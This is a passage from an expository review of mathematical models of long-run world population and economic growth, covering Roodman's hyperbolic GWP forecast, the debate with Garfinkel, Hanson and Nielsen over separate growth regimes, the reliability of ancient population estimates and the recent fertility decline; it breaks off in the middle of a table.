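Literacy spreads faster when there are more literate people to teach, more illiterate people to learn, and more surplus to pay for schools. Literacy slows population growth mainly because educated women have fewer children. While the literate share of the population, L, is near zero, the model behaves like the hyperbola. As L approaches 1, population stops growing while income continues to rise.

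The equations also imply that the growth rate of N is always a/c times the growth rate of L, so population is tied to literacy, with N proportional to L^(a/c). If a equals c, a world that is half literate already has half its maximum population. Population growth can never fall below zero, because 1 − L cannot. The model can therefore describe the slowdown since the 1960s, but not a country whose population shrinks because its fertility has stayed below replacement.

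#### Parents who choose

Those equations make births fall as literacy rises, without modelling anyone's decisions. Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, which Roodman calls perhaps the most comprehensive of its kind, instead starts from parents who have limited time and must choose between more children and better educated ones. Education is more valuable when techniques change quickly, because it helps people cope with the unfamiliar. For most of history techniques changed slowly, so schooling brought little benefit, and parents spent any gain in income on more children, which kept incomes down.

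The growing population gradually sped up invention, as in Kremer's model. Once invention was fast enough to make schooling worthwhile, parents began to educate their children, and educated workers sped up invention further. At first, higher incomes still let families afford more children as well as more schooling. Later, the incentive to educate children outweighed the effect of higher incomes, and parents had fewer children. Galor has since argued that this incentive is the main reason for the fall in births. Worldwide, women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

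This gives a reason for the downward half of Kremer's curve, which he had assumed, and explains why fertility fell after economic growth sped up rather than before. But the model is much harder to test. Besides a handful of constants, it needs two functions, one for how education and population affect the pace of invention and one for how education and that pace affect workers' skills. The theory gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it predicts the order of events but not when they happen.

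#### Carrying capacity as a third variable

Taagepera derived the population hyperbola from linked equations for people and technology in 1976, well before Kremer. His 2014 model adds the Earth's carrying capacity C, the number of people it can support at a given time. A larger population speeds up the growth of technology, and technology raises C towards an ultimate limit U. Population N grows in proportion to the gap between C and N.

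He could not solve the three equations directly, so he found a formula with five constants that follows the hyperbola until about 1900 and then levels off at 10.2 billion. From 400 CE onwards it mostly stays within 5% of the estimates, with larger errors around the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and 1850. Its value for 2025 is 8.0 billion, about 3% below the actual figure, which is a respectable result for a curve fitted to data up to 2010. It fits badly before 400 CE, giving 47 million people for 10,000 BCE, thirteen times the usual estimate.

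Taagepera found it encouraging that his population ceiling, which he estimated from centuries of population totals, matched the United Nations figure, which is based on ages and birth rates. But in his equations growth stops because the planet fills up, while the United Nations expects it to stop because people have fewer children. He conceded that his formula does not explain the actual process.

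The third variable, C, also adds less than it appears to. Nobody has measured it, so he calculated it from the population curve, as N plus the growth rate divided by a constant. His estimates that capacity was 1.5 times the population in 400 CE and 2.26 times around 1920 therefore add no information to the population figures. When he tried to calculate technology the same way, his preliminary results agreed with the equations before 1900 but not after 1950.

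The table shows how many numbers are needed to calculate a population path from each model, counting its constants and a starting level for each variable. The six in the literacy model are better justified than the nine in Taagepera's, because the literacy model can be tested against separate data on income and literacy.

| Model | Numbers needed | Flat income before 1800 | Slower population growth after the 1960s |
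|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of 1960 | 3 | income not included | no |
| Kremer, fixed subsistence | 2 | assumed | no |
| Kremer, gradual adjustment | at least 4, plus a curve for population growth | population nearly keeps pace with technology | births fall at high incomes |
| Lee | 8 | population growth rises with income | technology lowers population growth |
| Korotayev, population and surplus | 4 | surplus too small to notice | no |
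| Korotayev and colleagues, with literacy | 6 | surplus too small to notice | education lowers births |
| Galor and Weil | a handful, plus two functions | parents turn extra income into children | parents choose education over numbers |
| Taagepera | 9 | income not included | the Earth approaches its limit |

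## When several interacting variables behave like one

Kremer could describe history with a single equation for population because he assumed that income per person stays at subsistence. Roodman looked for a more general justification. He extended the models of Lee and Kremer so that every input to production depended on output, then worked out when the whole system behaves like one growing quantity.

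### Four inputs fed by one output

In this system the world runs a single production process with four inputs that can grow: technology (A), business capital (K), population (P) and human capital (H), which means people's skills and education. A fifth input, natural resources, stays fixed at 1. Output is

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3

The exponents on K, P and H add up to 0.9 because natural resources account for the missing tenth. Society puts a fixed share of output into each input, and each input also wears out at a constant rate:

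- growth of A = 0.025 · Y / A^1.5 − 0.001
- growth of K = 0.25 · Y / K − 0.03
- growth of P = 0.2 · Y / (P · A^0.1) − 0.02
- growth of H = 0.04 · Y · A^0.1 / H − 0.02

Roodman based the shares on recent world spending. Research gets 2.5% of output, capital 25% and education 4%. Population gets 20%, double the share spent on health, to allow for food and other necessities. The 2% yearly loss of population corresponds to a life expectancy of 50. The equation for A is the idea production function with research spending in place of researchers, λ = 1 and β = 1.5. The last two equations include small powers of A, whose size Roodman chose arbitrarily, to represent the argument that better technology leads parents to have fewer, better educated children.

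Substituting the formula for Y into the four growth equations turns each of them into a product of powers of A, K, P and H, minus depreciation. The exponents form a table, which he calls the matrix B:

| Effect on the growth rate of | of A | of K | of P | of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology (A) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Capital (K) | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Population (P) | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
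| Human capital (H) | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The top row means, for example, that 1% more capital makes the growth rate of technology 0.3% higher (a rate of 2% becomes 2.006%), before depreciation. In compact form, the system is

growth of y = s · y^B + δ

where y now stands for the whole list of inputs, s for the investment shares and δ for the depreciation rates. It is the general growth equation used for single quantities, with a table in place of the one number B.

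All the numbers on the diagonal are negative, so the growth of any input slows if it grows alone. Acceleration comes entirely from the links between inputs. If all four double together, the growth rate rises by 32% for technology, 74% for population, 87% for capital and 100% for human capital, again before depreciation.

A variable with a row of zeros is exogenous, because nothing in the system affects its growth. If only some rows are zero, the system is partly endogenous. Solow's model is an example, with rows of zeros for labour and technology. In a fully endogenous system, every variable affects the growth of every other, directly or through other variables.

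### Why growth does not stay steady

For an input to grow at a constant rate, the product of powers in its growth equation must stay constant. If z is the list of growth rates, this requires

B · z = 0

In the four-input system, capital grows steadily only if output grows at the same rate. Human capital must grow slightly faster than output and population slightly slower, and the two differences cancel. Capital, human capital and population together have a weight of 0.9 in production, so output must then grow ten times as fast as technology. But technology grows steadily only if output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology, because β is 1.5. Both conditions can hold only when nothing grows.

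Steady growth would be possible if β were exactly 10. For any smaller β, a standstill is also unstable, so the system eventually explodes or decays. Bloom and colleagues' US estimates are far below 10. When Roodman reworked them by adjusting research spending for consumer prices instead of skilled workers' wages, he got a β of 4.0. The system can therefore still tend to explode even if ideas become much harder to find.

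The limit of 10 is 1 divided by the resource share of 0.1. If land's share were a third, Kremer's upper figure, the limit would be 3, and a β of 4.0 would be enough to prevent an explosion. The result therefore depends heavily on the resource share, which is hard to estimate for the modern economy and even harder for ancient ones.

If some variables are exogenous, the condition B · z = 0 has to hold only for the endogenous rows, and the exogenous growth rates enter it as given numbers. For example, if β is 4 and population grows by 1% a year whatever happens to output, the remaining three equations settle at output growth of about 2.1% a year. With population growth of 2%, output growth doubles to about 4.2%, and with a constant population it falls to zero. Steady growth in such models is a multiple of a rate that the modeller supplied. Roodman compares output in Solow's model to a ship and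 technology to an anchor dragging along the seabed, too light to hold the ship in place but heavy enough to limit its speed.

This instability explains why Roodman's two runs, which started at 0.03117 and 0.03107, ended so differently. In both, the initial population is larger than the economy can support, so it falls for about 500 years. The system then almost stops changing, with investment barely replacing what wears out, and a tiny surplus or shortfall of investment determines the outcome. Roodman chose the higher value so that the explosion would come around 1800. The equations have no general solution, so he had to run the simulation to find out what each starting point led to.

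### How the system reduces to one equation

In a fully endogenous system, each variable's growth rate depends on powers of the other variables, so if one variable goes to infinity, the others do so on the same date. Otherwise, all the variables collapse together, each shrinking at its own depreciation rate.

Roodman went further and argued that each exploding variable then follows a one-variable equation with an exponent set by the largest eigenvalue of B. B is a matrix that converts percentage changes in the four inputs into percentage changes in their growth rates. Most combinations of changes come out in different proportions, but for a few, called eigenvectors, B multiplies every change by the same number, the eigenvalue.

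One such combination is 1% more technology, 1.30% more capital, 1.24% more population and 1.36% more human capital. It raises the four growth rates by 0.67%, 0.87%, 0.83% and 0.91%, which is 0.67 times each of the original changes. The eigenvalue is therefore 0.67. It is the only positive one; the others are −1 (twice) and −1.27. A negative eigenvalue means that getting ahead in that particular combination slows growth, so those imbalances tend to correct themselves. Near the singularity depreciation is also too small to matter, which leaves

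growth of y ≈ constant · y^0.67

for each input. For output, he divides the eigenvalue by 1.9, the sum of all the exponents in the production formula, and gets a scale effect of 0.35.

The shared exponent is only an approximation. Without depreciation, the system has an exact explosive solution, which Roodman gives in a footnote. In that solution, all the inputs reach infinity on the same date and each follows a one-variable equation, but their exponents differ. With his parameters, they are 0.85 for technology, 0.61 for population, 0.57 for capital and 0.53 for human capital. The exact exponent for output is 0.36, so his approximation works well for gross world product, the variable he was interested in.

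### The random model and its estimates

Roodman used this result to justify fitting one equation to GWP. He also wanted to include chance, partly because a random model can imitate a deterministic system whose outcome depends on immeasurably small differences. His equation is

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · √(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The bracket contains hyperbolic growth and depreciation. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every instant, and σ sets its size. The square root makes shocks larger in a bigger economy. It is there for mathematical convenience, because it makes X = Y^(−B) follow an equation that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that economists have since used in finance. X shrinks as output grows, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero, much as in Yakovenko's plot of 1/N. The drawback is that B controls both the acceleration and the size of the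 shocks, so the fit may give a wrong estimate of how random history has been.

Feller's solution gives the probability of any GWP figure, given the figure before it. Roodman chose the parameters that make the 35 observations in his preferred sample most probable. When he tested the method on simulated histories with a known B, its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the kind of regression Kremer used.

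His preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE and uses one observation per decade after 1950, gives a scale effect of 0.55 (standard error 0.05) and a median explosion year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that the economy never explodes, about 10^−69, looks absurdly small because it assumes the equation is correct. It covers only the chance that shocks push a $74 trillion economy back into decay.

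Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the result. Roodman reran the fit after shifting every observation down by its margin of error, which divides the earliest figure by 2.7, and the median moved only to 2050. Shifting them all up moved it to 2043. The choice of modern data matters more. Using every year after 1950, instead of every tenth, lowers B to 0.43 and moves the median to 2073. He prefers the ten-year spacing because yearly figures include short booms and slumps that cancel out, and fitting the equation to them would understate the tendency to accelerate. This is reasonable, but ten-year spacing also gives less weight to the decades in which growth failed to accelerate.

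If conventional inputs have constant returns, Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B, the scale effect, implies a β of about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.18. At that value, an extra dollar of research would add about as much to technology now as it did in antiquity. Under the same definition, β is 4.0 for the United States since 1930. Roodman concludes that ideas may have become harder to find in recent decades, with no clear trend over the longer run. But a forecast for this century depends mainly on the recent value.

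### Why he does not expect infinity

Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation no longer holds, and he names three of its limitations. It assumes that discoveries spread instantly and that investment pays off continuously. Real economies take time to adopt anything, so growth would come in finite steps, and output would get very large without becoming infinite. The equation also fixes the share of output that goes into each input, although people would adjust those shares as circumstances changed. Finally, it omits the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior.

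To explore physical limits, he made natural resources R endogenous in the four-input system. They start at 1, regrow by 0.1% a year and lose an amount equal to 1% of output:

change in R per year = 0.001 · R − 0.01 · Y

While output is less than a tenth of R, resources accumulate, and the extra input brings the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Once output passes that level, the economy uses resources faster than they regrow. Because the takeoff is so steep, resources then plunge, and the same links that produced the explosive growth drive output to zero.

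Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic, since the people in it never switch to another energy source or cut back. He uses it only to show that an accelerating model can match the historical record without ever reaching infinity, so an infinite forecast is not enough reason to reject the whole class of models. He expects that some kind of economic explosion would follow if the long-run pattern continued, and considers AI its most plausible cause.

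### Testing the reduction against the record

The one-variable equation describes the system only close to a singularity, and the world economy doesn't appear to be close to one. The derivation assumes that depreciation is negligible compared with growth, which would require growth rates many times higher than today's. In Roodman's parameters, capital wears out by 3% a year. If capital grows at roughly 3% a year, along with output, half of all investment replaces worn-out capital.

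If the variables really were converging on a shared singularity, separate fits should also give roughly the same date. Roodman fitted the same equation to three world series:

| Series | Scale effect B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 |
| GWP | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |
| Population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |

The singularity date for population is more than a century later than the one for GWP, presumably because fertility fell. He warns that the equation suits population and income per person less well, since people need output to produce more people, and nobody can invest income per person. This is a good reason to distrust the dates for those two variables, but it also means that the evidence for a common singularity comes from GWP alone.

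The single equation also handles early history poorly. The Malthusian explanation of flat premodern incomes requires at least two interacting variables, so Roodman acknowledges that a one-variable model may miss both the long stasis and the later takeoff. When he fitted the equation to data going back to one million BCE, it gave a 98% probability that humanity would never take off, and only one of 99 simulated histories did. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the problem, but mostly because it leaves out the stasis that the equation couldn't explain.

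Even after 10,000 BCE, the model's errors follow a pattern. Roodman fitted the model to the data before each date and then checked where actual GWP fell in the predicted distribution. GWP was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, but low in the distribution at all four dates since 1990. Independent shocks would scatter the high and low results instead of grouping them. A system with separate variables could produce both runs, for example if education first spread quickly and births then fell.

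### Replies to the forecast

*How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a ruler on Roodman's chart to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. But the post advises against using the model for this purpose, because other forecasting models draw on more relevant information. It recommends the model only for answering people who call such a change unprecedented or out of line with history.

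Even that limited use needs care, because the equation calculates growth from the level of GWP alone, not from the current growth rate. For 2019, Roodman's preferred parameters give 7.1%, but actual growth averaged about 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2019. In a hyperbolic model, the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. That is about 25 years at 7.1% and 52 years at 3.5%, which moves the date from the mid-2040s to about 2071. This correction could go too far if growth in the 2010s was unusually slow, but the error has persisted. When Roodman ended the same series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with data through 2019.

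The most serious problem is the equation for population. In the four-input system, more output always supports more people, and better technology weakens this link only slightly. Output per person has nearly tripled since 1968, so the flow of new people should have risen about two and a half times, but world population growth has halved.

If population no longer responds to output, the inputs that don't respond to it account for 0.4 of production (0.1 for resources and 0.3 for people) instead of 0.1. The value of β below which the system explodes then drops from 10 to about 2.6. Roodman's β of 4.0 for the United States lies between these two values, so the economy explodes if more output leads to more people and settles into steady growth if it doesn't. With the β of 0.8 implied by the long record, it explodes either way, but then growth should have kept accelerating after fertility fell,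 and it did not.

The forecast of 2047 therefore assumes a feedback that has been weakening for more than half a century. AI could restore it if machines did the work of people and more output bought more machines. But the date comes from past growth in GWP, which contains no information about when such machines will exist. The model can still help estimate how fast growth might accelerate once the feedback is restored.

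These objections all accept that growth accelerated along one continuous curve for most of the past twelve thousand years, a claim the researcher Ben Garfinkel disputes.

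## Does the historical record show one accelerating trend or several separate regimes?

Kremer and Roodman explain the whole record with one feedback between people, output and ideas. They treat the industrial revolution as the steep part of a curve that began with farming or earlier. Many economic historians instead describe a few long periods, each with its own typical growth rate, separated by short transitions in which the economy changed in kind. Under a single feedback, acceleration is normal and should resume unless something blocks it. But if the regimes are separate, growth has jumped about twice, which is very little evidence about whether it will jump again.

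Graphs can make the single curve look convincing. Roodman plots GWP against the years remaining until 2050, with both axes logarithmic, so a hyperbola that ends in 2050 becomes a straight line and both revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations" around it. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, likewise finds that growth rates rise roughly linearly with the size of the economy in figures compiled by the economist Brad DeLong. But Roodman's time axis gives about 40% of its width to the years since 1700, so his graph shows clearly that growth sped up overall but gives much less evidence about whether it was already speeding up between 5000 BCE and 1500.

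### Garfinkel's tests

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined those earlier centuries to test the claim that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of total output rose in proportion to output. Everyone agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, so he argued that only earlier data can test the claim. Fitting the growth equation to the whole series gives a scale effect B well above zero even for a population that stands still until 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year.

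He fitted that equation to the old population estimates, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until the data reached about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above 0 for most end dates, but this effect disappeared without the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Whether it is fair to remove that interval depends on whether one reads it as the slow early end of a smooth curve or as the transition to farming.

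These tests show that the premodern figures don't establish acceleration. They don't establish constant growth either, because a range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes zero but extends almost to Roodman's 0.55.

Garfinkel also looked at newer evidence from archaeologists, who estimate a region's past population by counting remains from each period, such as charcoal and human bones, and correcting for the loss of older material. Most of their graphs show a burst of growth lasting a few thousand years, which they often attribute to intensive farming, and then a flat or falling population. Growth during the bursts was about as fast as the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. This looks more like steps than a smooth curve. However, Garfinkel worked from published graphs without statistical analysis, and put the chance that these data were useless for the question at about one in three. The AI researcher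 Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the bursts come at different dates in different regions, and that simulated histories from a smooth model with random shocks look much the same.

Garfinkel leans towards separate regimes mostly because of history. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, with something like 30 times as many people, made negligible technical progress in the same period. Preindustrial economies also got most of their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited output per worker until coal removed the limit. Christiano answered that China might have industrialised a few centuries later, and that such a gap is ordinary noise in a model like Roodman's, where the shocks amount to about 500 years. He may be right, but then the place and approximate date of the industrial revolution can hardly count as evidence for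 or against the model.

### Whether B is 1 or merely above 0

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused too much on whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's theory. Any B above 0 leads to a singularity, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out B = 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this. He had started with B = 1 and only partly moved away from it, because the archaeological graphs were too rough to support any finer distinction than 0 versus 1. He proposed the standard that, with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 CE and a realistic treatment of random shocks, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5.

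Roodman also objected that Garfinkel never specified how errors behave. Any curve fits any data if an error term can absorb whatever is left over. Long runs of errors with the same sign are evidence of a wrong curve, and Kremer had at least checked for them. Roodman's own model has such a run, with output well above its predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913. He conceded that growth may be best seen as episodic, and that the episodes may all be in the past.

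Garfinkel, Roodman and Christiano didn't settle which years should count. Garfinkel wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the industrial revolution, so he used the years before it. Roodman wanted a forecast, and for that it makes no sense to discard the later data, which are the best available. Christiano argued that acceleration tends to come after a certain number of doublings of output, not of years. By DeLong's figures, output rose about 37-fold in the twentieth century, which is just over five doublings. Population also doubled just over five times in the ten thousand years before 1 CE. On Christiano's view the two periods deserve roughly equal weight, while a regression that treats every year alike gives the older period a hundred times as much weight as the twentieth century.

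### Hanson's growth modes

The most developed model with separate regimes is older than this debate. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated world output over two million years as a sum of exponentials:

output = c₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each term is a growth mode with a fixed doubling time T and a constant c that sets its size. At any date, the economy's growth rate is the average of the modes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. The fastest mode keeps gaining share, so the average rises until that mode makes up nearly all output, and then levels off.

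For example, a farming mode that doubles every 860 years grows by 0.08% a year, and an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years grows by 4.6%. When industry is 1% of output, total growth is about 0.13%. A century later, industry is half of output and total growth is about 2.3%. Growth has sped up about eighteenfold, although each mode's growth rate is constant and doesn't depend on the size of the economy. Without a new mode, growth levels off at 4.6% and never reaches a singularity.

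The historical transition was slower than this, so the sum needs an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson found hard to interpret. He therefore also combined the modes with a formula that has an adjustable exponent a:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes. When a = 1, the formula gives their sum. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a near 0 makes it very gradual. His estimates of a were 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and workers, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

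| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Became largest | Doubling time, adjustable formula | Became largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

By Hanson's measure, the average error was 1.8% for the sum, 1.7% for the adjustable formula and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favours the modes, since his two mode-based models have eight adjustable numbers each and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The hunting mode is also nearly an assumption, because he had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE, both from anthropologists who reported that they could not reject exponential growth.

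He also refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, very close to the actual 37-fold. The adjustable formula, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. In the full version of that formula, if industry became half of the mixture in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years (growth of 11% a year), world growth in 2020 should have been about 5.5%. It averaged about 3.5% in the 2010s. The leading model with separate regimes and Roodman's smooth model both predicted more growth than occurred.

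#### A further mode

Hanson then estimated when the next mode might come, assuming that it would speed growth up by about as much as earlier modes had and that the industrial mode would last for about as many doublings of output as earlier ones. In his preferred version, each new mode was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the last, so the next doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date of the change is much less certain. Counting doublings of total output puts it in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote, while counting only doublings of the dominant mode puts it in 2067 or 2075. The extrapolation depends on two transitions, or three if one accepts the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

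Roodman points out that the equation implies all the modes existed from the start, with industry already growing among our ape-like ancestors. Taken literally, the equation makes the farming mode about 10^700 times smaller two million years ago than in 4700 BCE, which cannot describe anything real. The model has no mechanism for a new mode to arise later.

Hanson suggests that a faster growth mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, or that the chance of finding one may rise with size. Growth would then be steady within each regime, and the scale effect would apply only to the transitions, with a larger economy reaching the next regime sooner. If such jumps continued, each regime would be far shorter than the last, and the series would end in a singularity, as hyperbolic growth does.

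The separate-regimes model does not rule out a future growth explosion. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky thinks this model would somewhat weaken his case for explosive growth this century but not defeat it. Garfinkel put the chance of at least one more jump above 50% if the model is right, though lower than the hyperbolic model implies. Because there have been only two past jumps, that estimate depends heavily on prior beliefs.

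### Nielsen's three hyperbolas

A third account combines the two readings. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, plotted 1 divided by population against time, as Yakovenko later did, and found three straight stretches, each corresponding to a different hyperbola.

| Period | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end | Date at which that hyperbola becomes infinite |
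|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 0.010% | 0.252% | about 100 BCE |
| 500–1200 CE | 0.066% | 0.123% | 2013 |
| 1400–1950 CE | 0.157% | 1.142% | 2037 |

Between the first two stretches, growth fell to about a quarter of its earlier rate. Nielsen links the break after 1200 to five disasters, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, which together killed about 89 million people. Population then followed a hyperbola about 30% steeper than before. He finds no break at the industrial revolution and concludes that the take-off economists try to explain never happened.

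The slowdown around year 1 probably helps to explain Garfinkel's result. Growth that speeds up, drops back and speeds up again can give a B near zero over the whole period, even if it was accelerating most of the time. But Nielsen's fit was easier to achieve than it looks, because he chose the breaks after seeing the data and gave each stretch two constants of its own. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) extended the analysis to two million years and again found three stages, but with breaks at 27,000 BCE and 510 CE. Nielsen's claim about the industrial revolution also concerns only population. Population could have grown smoothly while income per person changed suddenly, and most accounts of the take-off try to explain income.

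### Where the old numbers come from

Agreement between estimates of past population is weak evidence that they are accurate, as the economic historian Timothy Guinnane shows in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). Nielsen calls the data since year 1 "of exceptionally good quality" because independent estimates for most dates lie within 10% of their average. But most long-run work draws on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), in which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones adjusted their totals to stay close to earlier ones. For most countries, their figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. The earliest evidence they cite for Burma is a count of houses from 1783, yet they give its population back to 400 BCE. They give Afghanistan exactly half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and they give 35% of countries the same growth between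 1 and 1000 CE.

Some of the population figures are also the compilers' judgments of how many people a country's economy could feed. Anyone who uses these figures to measure economic growth is partly measuring the compilers' opinion of the economy.

Angus Maddison, whose series Roodman and many others use, relied extensively on the *Atlas* for the years before 1500. He changed 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Guinnane regards more recent estimates for Africa, by Ewout Frankema and a colleague, as better reasoned, but those estimates start from unreliable colonial censuses and borrow growth rates from other continents. Output figures are not independent evidence either, since DeLong calculated ancient income from population, using an assumed link between income and population growth. *The Practice & Scope of Economic History*, DeLong's 2026 course page,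 introduces his long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

#### The population in year 1

The most important guess is McEvedy and Jones's population for year 1. They put it about 100 million below the accepted total for the year 1000 because, they explained, this fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve". According to Guinnane, they believed that population had grown at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. Premodern growth looks nearly constant in Garfinkel's regression, but this may partly reflect their assumption. Garfinkel warned against reading much into the regression and called many of the data points close to armchair guesses.

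The figure for year 1 also largely decides how much growth sped up before the modern era. In the estimates Kremer used, population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, and his growth rates put it at about 545 million in 1600. The general growth equation can join these two points with any value of B, but each value passes through a different population in year 1. Without random shocks, the results are:

| Scale effect B | Population in year 1 (millions) |
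|---|---|
| 0 (constant growth) | 277 |
| 0.25 | 172 |
| 0.55 (close to Roodman's estimate) | 78 |
| 1 (Kremer's theory) | 28 |

The *Atlas* figure of 170 million corresponds to a B of about 0.25, a slight acceleration, while 277 million corresponds to a B of 0, or no acceleration. Published estimates for year 1 differ from their average by up to 30% either way, so they are too uncertain to distinguish between these values of B. None of the estimates is as low as 78 million, which counts against a smooth curve with B near 0.55 before 1600. However, shocks could have pushed population in the Roman and Han Chinese world well above its trend.

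Modern population growth is far faster than ancient growth, even with generous allowances for error in the ancient figures. If there were only 1 million people in 10,000 BCE and as many as 400 million in year 1, average growth would still have been just 0.06% a year, about a twentieth of the rate in 1950. But the evidence is too weak to show whether growth sped up between the spread of farming and 1500, whether farming societies had one steady growth rate, or where Nielsen's breaks fall. Changing the ancient figures barely changes Roodman's forecast, so they also give it little support.

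### What a test would need

To separate the two readings, researchers would first need population estimates for several dates between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE that do not assume any pattern of growth. As the table shows, the estimates would have to be accurate to within about 20% just to tell a B of 0 from one of 0.25, and Roodman's margin of error for year 1 is 75%. Counts of dated remains are the most promising source, provided that archaeologists can check them against places with real censuses. The check is needed because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, which can look like a change in population.

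The estimates would also have to be regional, because if farming or industry raised growth abruptly in one place after another, the world total could still follow a smooth curve. The smooth theory predicts that growth in a connected region rises with its population well before any revolution, while the regime theory predicts no such rise. The difference might not show up in output alone. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

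Researchers would then need to model random shocks properly under both theories, so that they could compare how probable each makes the same data and penalise the one with more adjustable parameters. Roodman has written such a model for the smooth curve. Nobody in the exchange had one for regimes, and Roodman said he knew of no simple equations that produce growth in episodes. Until someone writes them, "separate regimes" covers everything from Hanson's clean exponentials to the possibility Garfinkel found most likely, irregular growth under a rough ceiling that rose from one era to the next.

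## What happened when richer people had fewer children

The world population growth rate has more than halved since its peak in the late 1960s, while income per person has kept rising. Economists can date that peak closely because most governments were counting their people by then, but they may never agree on how growth behaved before 1700.

Demographers call the fall of death rates and then of birth rates as countries grow richer the demographic transition. Before industrialisation, up to half of all children died before the age of five, according to CHIP's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026) ("Has humanity stopped reproducing?"). Parents kept having large families for some decades after death rates fell, so populations grew quickly.

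### How the feedback broke

In Kremer's account, incomes rose once technology improved too fast for population to keep up. If land's share of output is a third and technology improves by 2% a year, population would have to grow by 6% a year to hold income at subsistence, and no large population can grow that fast.

The feedback was then weaker but still positive, because richer parents could keep more children alive. It reversed when parents began to have fewer children as they got richer, which Galor and Weil attribute to the growing value of education. From then on, better technology went with slower population growth.

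A popular version of this argument dates the change to 1960, when the doubling time of the world economy stopped getting shorter. Before then, extra wealth fed more people, who had more ideas, but modern societies spend it on schooling and machines instead. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but cannot invent anything, so the number of inventors no longer rises with output.

The argument describes the mechanism well, but the timing is wrong. World economic growth slowed in the early 1970s, and nearly everyone doing research then was born before 1950, well before the worldwide fall in births. Research effort didn't stall either, because the share of people doing research was rising, though each researcher added less to growth. Fewer births can slow technology only later, once smaller generations reach working age and the share of people in research stops rising.

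### Low fertility without high income

Models of the demographic transition usually tie births to income or schooling, and for a long time this worked. Some of the fertility gap between rich and poor countries remains. Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* puts the United States, Britain and France at 1.5 to 1.6 births per woman, and Somalia and Chad at 5.9. But Thailand had 0.87 births per woman in 2025, Colombia 1.01 and Iran 1.35, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. All three are much poorer than France, so a model based on income alone would predict far too many births in each.

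In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) try to explain this pattern by fitting a model to 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. The model separates fertility into a component that all countries share and a trend for each country. The shared component peaked in 1978, and the national trends now drive fertility down. Of those trends, 219 point downwards and none has levelled off. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), fertility has fallen most outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling.

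They conclude that housing costs, smartphones and other commonly cited causes cannot account for all this. They suggest "modernity itself" as the cause, meaning a society of large organisations and formal credentials that makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They reached this explanation by elimination and call it a conjecture. Nobody has measured modernity in this sense, so forecasters can't use it to predict where the fall will stop. Marginal Revolution suggests birth control as another cause, since many women got real access to it long after it was officially available.

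Their arithmetic is more useful for forecasting. CHIP describes their example of 100 women, whose family sizes change like this:

| Number of children | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 26 |
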